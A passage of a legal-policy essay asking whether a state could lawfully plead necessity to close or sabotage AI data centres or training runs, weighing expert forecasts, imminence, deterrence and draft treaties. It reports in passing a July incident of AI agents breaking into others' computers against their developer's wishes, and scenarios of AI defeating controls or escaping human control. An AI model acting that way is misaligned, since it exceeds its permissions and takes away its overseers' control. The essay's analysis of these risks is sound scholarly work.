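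Which state makes the plea also matters. A government with major AI developers on its own territory can usually regulate them without breaking a treaty, so it has some control over the choices it fears. A country with no such developers has much less control because the danger depends on decisions made abroad, and it would be harsh to tell it to wait and see how they turn out. In that case, a court should estimate from the evidence what those decisions are likely to be. But such a country might also find it harder to show that closing one data centre would reduce the risk.

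Misuse raises a similar problem, because no one can predict whether a particular person will try to use AI to make a biological weapon. But if millions of people could get the necessary help, a court might accept a statistical estimate of the chance that at least one of them will try, much as insurers estimate the risk of arson.

### Hungary's evidence and the evidence about AI

The state's evidence resembles Hungary's in 1989, which is a problem for its case. Hungary's scientists considered the risk unacceptable but could not say that harm would follow, and Druzin and colleagues describe the position of most experts who warn about AI in nearly the same terms. These experts do not claim that extinction is highly probable, only that the risk is unclear and therefore cannot be discounted, which in law amounts to uncertainty.

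In both records, proof may also come too late. The most direct way to learn whether people can control a much more capable AI system would be to build one, and by then the answer might be useless.

In other respects the evidence about AI is stronger than Hungary's. Thousands of AI researchers have estimated a probability, however roughly, while Hungary's scientists gave none. Some of the people building AI are themselves warning of the danger, whereas the Academy complained that the dams' designers and builders had never properly considered the environment. AI agents have also already done some of what the pessimists feared, in an incident that independent investigators examined. A state citing AI would therefore not be relying on uncertainty alone.

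The harm Hungary feared had precedents, such as the erosion that upstream dams had contributed to. Nobody has seen an AI system cause mass death, so the mechanism by which one might do so is more speculative than Hungary's, even though the warnings are louder and come from better-placed people.

### The four standards applied

Whether the evidence establishes a peril depends on how sure the state must be. The table lists the four standards of likelihood from strictest to loosest, for a state that pleads a peril of mass death or extinction.

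| Standard | Best case that the state meets it | Best case that it does not | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certain and inevitable" | A few specialists, such as Yampolskiy, consider catastrophe almost certain | Survey medians of 5 to 10 per cent mean that most experts do not expect one, and governments can still change course | Fails |
| "Sufficiently certain" | The Court gave no number, and Barnett and Scher consider catastrophe highly likely on the present course | The Court used the phrase to reject a distant danger that scientists could not evaluate, and estimates for AI differ ten-thousandfold | Almost certainly fails |
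| "Clearly established" | A peril is a risk, and tests, the July attack and insiders' warnings all support the existence of one | The tests and the attack do not reach mass death, and the international review found that current systems lack the necessary capabilities | Disputed, but probably fails |
| "Could not reasonably be excluded" | Even the sceptical forecasters gave 0.12 per cent, and many well-informed people give far more | Some experts consider the chance negligible, and nobody can prove that any risk is zero | Probably passes, but the standard never became law |

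The row for "clearly established" matters most, because the standard in the ILC's commentary is the most favourable to the state of those with any real authority. Whether the state meets it depends on what the evidence has to make clear. The state would argue that it only has to establish a risk, and that nobody who has read METR's findings can sensibly deny one.

The company's lawyers would reply that it must also be clear what harm is being risked. The July attack clearly establishes that AI agents can break into other people's computers against their developer's wishes, but not that later systems will kill a large part of humanity. The evidence for that consists mostly of forecasts that the people who collected them treat as rough. The lawyers' view seems the better one on the present record. Accepting the forecasts alone would mean treating sincere and widespread apprehension as a peril,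 which the Court refused to do in the Danube case.

Manton's test would probably lead to the same result. The state has some scientific basis for its claim, which is more than he thought Hungary had, but a chance of 5 or 10 per cent is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. Because he leaves open how far precaution should lower the required probability, a sympathetic judge could find for the state and still follow his reasoning. The size of the expected harm would tempt a judge to do so, but under a threshold test it cannot replace proof that the harm is likely enough.

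Better evidence could change the answer fairly quickly. If a government tested the models running in the data centre, found that they could repeatedly defeat its controls, and had other governments' experts confirm the results, it would have something close to the "proper risk assessment procedure" that Crawford described in 1999. It would still need evidence linking the failure of those controls to mass deaths, such as a demonstration that the same models could help make a dangerous pathogen.

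The state might instead plead a smaller danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or causes 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and the July attack is much more direct evidence of the cyberattack risk. A court could more easily accept this peril as established. But it could not then assess gravity as if the state had proved a risk of extinction, and the loss of 50 lives might not threaten an essential interest of the state.

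## Whether a catastrophe from AI could count as imminent

Even if a court accepted that AI poses a peril of mass death, the state would still have to show that the peril was imminent when it acted. "Imminent" could mean near in time, inevitable unless someone intervenes, or about to become impossible to prevent. Whether the peril was imminent depends partly on when AI systems might become capable of causing a catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates of that differ by decades.

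### When dangerous capabilities might arrive

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean, roughly, a system so good that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

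The forecasters' most important evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI itself. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4 per cent. That is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but also a reason to expect them to change again.

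The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong human professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast is a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying each by the 80 per cent gives, very roughly, an overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

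Part of the gap comes from definitions, because a system could surpass people at AI research long before it surpassed them in every office job. Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had been too cautious, superforecasters most of all. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

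A government acting in December 2026 could therefore argue in good faith that a dangerous capability was about a year away. A court could accept this and still find that the catastrophe was not near, because a superhuman AI researcher, once built, would still have to escape control or fall into the wrong hands, and mass death would have to follow. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although they urge companies to slow it.

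The state might answer that a peril is a risk, so it begins when the dangerous system starts running, even if the deaths come later. This brings the peril closer in time, but nearness alone is not enough, because the International Court of Justice held that imminence goes far beyond possibility. A system that arrives next year and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards poses a near but unlikely danger.

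### How a long horizon makes a risk look inevitable

The state could instead concede that the catastrophe may be far off and rely on the Court's exception for harm that is certain and inevitable. Estimates that put the probability of catastrophe at 5 or 10 per cent seem to rule this out, but a lawyer could arrive at a much higher probability by considering a longer period.

If the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 10 per cent and the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the decade is 90 per cent. The annual risk, *r*, must then satisfy (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, which makes *r* about 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for five such decades is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe within fifty years is 41 per cent. It rises to 88 per cent over two hundred years and passes 99 per cent after about 440. The lawyer could then point out that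 the Court's exception applies "however far off" the harm might be.

The calculation is correct only if the risk never changes. The table compares a constant risk with one that halves every decade, perhaps because people get better at controlling AI.

| Years from now | Chance of catastrophe if the risk stays constant | Chance if the risk halves every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 41% | 18% |
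| 100 | 65% | 19% |
| 200 | 88% | 19% |

If the risk keeps halving, the total stays below 19 per cent forever. Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth, and the risk could also rise. The risk depends on what companies, researchers and governments do, so the state cannot assume that it will stay the same. Over two centuries, governments would have far more opportunities to change course than Hungary and Czechoslovakia had in 1989.

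The 10 per cent may describe a one-time risk rather than a recurring one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a crate contains a bomb set to explode within ten years. If nothing has happened by then, the crate is safe, so the chance of an explosion over fifty years is also 10 per cent. Some of the uncertainty about AI is like this, because nobody yet knows whether people can control superhuman systems. If they can, later decades may be much safer.

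The lawyer's argument would also allow too many pleas of necessity. An event with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each decade has a 99 per cent chance of happening within about 46,000 years. If that made a peril "certain and inevitable", a state could plead necessity over almost any future war, epidemic or dam failure.

Projecting a risk over a long period is more reasonable when nobody can change its rate. For example, it can be practically certain that a city on an active fault will eventually have another large earthquake, whatever governments decide. Even then, a state would have to show that its breach would prevent the damage. Closing a data centre in 2026 would do little to reduce a risk spread over the next two centuries.

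### Whether the chance to act is running out

The last-chance reading of imminence suits the state better. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher goals that match what people want. If a company used such a system to build its successors, they expect the world would be in an extremely bad position. One simple model they use puts superintelligence about a year away if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion. A government that believed all this might think it had only months to act.

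But a deadline does not make the harm more likely. Even Arimatsu and Schmitt's version of the test requires reliable intelligence that serious damage is coming. People might also still be able to act after a superhuman AI researcher arrived, since they could switch it off for as long as they controlled the computers it ran on. To prove that this was the last chance to act, the state would need evidence of how quickly people would lose that control.

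A government could also make the same argument before every new generation of models, and a court would have no obvious way of telling when, if ever, the argument was right.

### Closing a foreign-owned data centre at home

A government might close a foreign company's data centre in breach of an investment treaty. If the computers there were only running existing models for customers, closing the centre would do little to prevent a catastrophe from a future model. The government would have a much stronger argument that the peril was imminent if the computers were three weeks from finishing the training of a system that the company expected to take over its research.

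Because the data centre is on its own territory, the government could also inspect it or order a temporary pause, which would harm the owner less even if it breached the treaty. Many investment treaties let a state take foreign property for a public purpose, without any breach to excuse, if it pays compensation and meets certain other conditions. These options might defeat the plea because closure was not the only way to guard against the peril, but they would not make the peril less imminent.

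The government would also have to show that the closure would help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A smaller country that closed one data centre would probably gain less. A short delay might be valuable if governments were about to agree on restrictions. Otherwise, the closure might mainly allow a different company to build the system first.

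On the evidence available in December 2026, general forecasts and the July attack on Hugging Face would not make this peril imminent. Evidence about the particular model could, for example if independent experts repeatedly found that an early version could defeat its controls and help cause mass deaths, and the company's own schedule showed that a more capable version would be running within weeks. The plea would be much stronger if the company had also refused to pause and could not easily move the work elsewhere. A court could then call the peril near in the ordinary sense, without relying on the exception for distant harm.

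### Interfering with a training run abroad

Suppose instead that the training run is in another country, and the government disrupts it with a cyber operation that causes no physical damage. The government needs an excuse only if the operation breaks an obligation, and it is not obvious that it does.

In *“Attacking” Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023), two American law professors consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development through cyber operations. They think some operations would stay below every relevant legal threshold. In their summary for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they explain that no rule makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself and that most operations would fall short of a use of force.

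The main obstacle Corn and Jensen discuss is the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Whether the operation is coercive depends on its intended outcome, so it might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Corn and Jensen want lawyers to judge each case separately, and they acknowledge that there is little state practice to rely on. They say they are not recommending such operations.

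Their analysis concerns competition between two powers, and it may be less favourable to a state trying to prevent a catastrophe. Forcing another country to give up a system it has decided to build looks much more like coercion than slowing a rival slightly, which might not be coercive. The state trying to prevent a catastrophe may therefore need an excuse when the competing state does not, even though it has the more serious reason for acting.

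Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States would struggle to justify an operation against it as self-defence. They also think that in most cases it would not be a prohibited intervention, so the United States usually could not justify the operation as a countermeasure. Necessity remains available in principle because it does not require the other state to have done anything wrong.

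The state would then have to prove that this training run, and not AI development in general, was about to produce a catastrophe. Most of its evidence would probably come from intelligence it did not want to disclose. The conclusion on imminence could change if several independent sources, such as an inspection and testimony from the developer's staff, agreed on what the system could do and when it would be ready. To meet the other conditions, the state would need to show that the host government had seen this evidence and refused to intervene, and that disruption would achieve more than a short delay.

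A state that sabotaged another state's AI training run would also have to consider the danger created by its own operation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Such a response to the loss of a training run may be improbable, but a state that justifies its operation by a small chance of catastrophe would have to count this risk too.

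### An armed strike

If the government bombed the foreign data centre, better evidence about AI would not make its plea of necessity valid. Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* treats the prohibition on the use of force as one. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* leaves open whether necessity could ever excuse the use of force, but a state that relied on that uncertainty would have a weak case.

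A state that wanted to strike a dangerous AI system in another country without that country's consent would have to argue self-defence or obtain authorisation from the United Nations Security Council. Self-defence requires an actual or imminent armed attack, and building a dangerous system is not ordinarily an attack.

A cyber operation used instead of missiles might also fall outside the plea if its physical effects were similar to those of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. According to the Lieber Institute summary, many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, though no state has formally said so.

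### Deterrence and the language of imminent threats

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not the law permits it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals because it may either lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. The rivals therefore have reason to threaten sabotage, and the threat should discourage the race.

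They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable. Their suggestions include explaining in advance how a state would escalate, building AI facilities far from cities and making data centres more transparent.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that powerful states will see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". They regard threats of sabotage as self-defence. Researchers at the think tank RAND had called such threats "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits the pursuit of total dominance.

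This may well be right as a prediction of how governments would react, but it does not make the threat imminent in law, because a state is not the sole judge of its own peril and mere apprehension is not enough. Domination also depends on a later choice by the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that no state could trust a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against it. That is a good reason to be afraid, but a court would also want evidence of what the rival was likely to do.

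Loss of control is a better basis for a plea, because it could endanger everyone even if the rival meant no harm. But a state that was also racing to build superintelligence would have difficulty making that plea. It might have contributed to the situation by pressuring its rival to hurry, which would bar the plea. The states most capable of sabotage are among the most likely to have this problem.

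Critics of the proposal mostly doubt that the deterrence would work. Wildeford and Delaney observe that AI improves gradually and partly out of sight, so a rival may not know when to respond. They also doubt that superintelligence would guarantee dominance, since the other side might be only months behind or might steal the system. Barnett and Scher add that the arrangement is stable only while states can see and disrupt one another's projects, which could change.

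Hendrycks has suggested a clearer line, which would be crossed when thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react, and that such research might progress too quickly for rivals to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, rivals would have months or years.

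A state that acts now would struggle to plead that it was its last chance, however quickly automated research could become dangerous. If the research would take months to become dangerous, the state can wait until it begins and still have time to respond. If it would take only days, the state may have to act before it begins, but then it cannot yet point to the research as evidence. Abecassis also thinks sabotage would probably only delay a determined rival, which makes it harder to argue that the breach would protect anything.

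Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about where the line is. They note that the law uses vague words such as "reasonable", and that uncertainty can make a rival more careful. But a court decides what was reasonable after hearing both sides. A government that keeps its line secret gives its rival no chance to dispute the evidence or stop before crossing the line.

They also expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. That could happen, and international custom could change too. For now, governments have not generally accepted that an attempt to build superintelligence is an imminent threat that entitles others to break their obligations.

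### Agreeing in advance on what evidence is enough

For AI, as for the dams, proof may come too late to be useful. States can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on what evidence triggers action. Suppose two countries share a river, and the upstream country owns an old dam. They could agree that the owner must lower the reservoir if a crack in the wall grows wider than five millimetres. The downstream country would then have to measure the crack, but not prove that the dam was going to burst. The 1969 convention on oil pollution works similarly.

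The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies this idea to superintelligence. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

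They admit that nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, so they set the limit low, below the amount used to train some existing models, including DeepSeek-R1. States would thus be agreeing in advance to accept some false alarms.

The treaty's executive council could also order an inspection if there were credible information about dangerous activity, and the country concerned would have to grant access within 24 hours. A government asked about a possible violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to explain itself.

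The draft's most far-reaching provision, Article XII, allows "protective actions" up to and including military force. A state could take them if it had credible evidence that someone was conducting prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to do so. The draft therefore requires the prohibited activity, rather than the catastrophe, to be under way or imminent. The state would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the council would review its action afterwards.

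This would make the evidence much easier to assess, since inspectors can count chips but cannot observe a future extinction. Disputes could still arise, because the article does not define "credible evidence" and better algorithms could make a dangerous system possible with less computing. The draft tries to deal with the second problem by restricting some research and letting a technical body adjust the limits. The council needs consensus to order an inspection, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. But each would also run its own verification programme.

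Article XII has a deeper legal problem, because it would also allow action against countries that never joined. Without their consent, a state that interfered with them would still need a defence under general international law. A treaty also cannot authorise force that a peremptory norm forbids. The draft relies on self-defence, which requires an imminent armed attack, and an agreement among members cannot remove that requirement for outsiders.

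Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Barnett and Scher propose an easier starting point, an "Off Switch": the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. Governments could build it without first agreeing that a halt was necessary. They would still have to decide what evidence should lead them to use it, which may be the hardest part to negotiate.

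### The diplomatic initiatives of late 2026

Governments began to discuss parts of this problem in November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, resulted from a meeting President Emmanuel Macron organised. The text, which also appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone.

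Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that signatories of the Call include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. The Call also provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak.

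The Call could still affect a later plea of necessity. Outside tests and incident alerts would give governments better evidence, and before breaking a treaty, they could ask a company to use the shutdown mechanism it had promised. If a state ignored these options, a court might doubt that its breach was the only way to avert the peril. But the Call does not specify what test result or incident would require a shutdown, or let one state act against another if a company refuses.

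Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain plans to take international AI standards to the G20, which includes both the United States and China, when it holds the group's presidency in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The disclosures could support an agreed trigger, but the Compact is still a proposal, and governments have not settled what would follow if a check revealed a serious danger.

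A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The framework could eventually include agreed evidence and a body to assess it, but his call created neither. He asked governments to finish within a year, by November 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive before governments finish.
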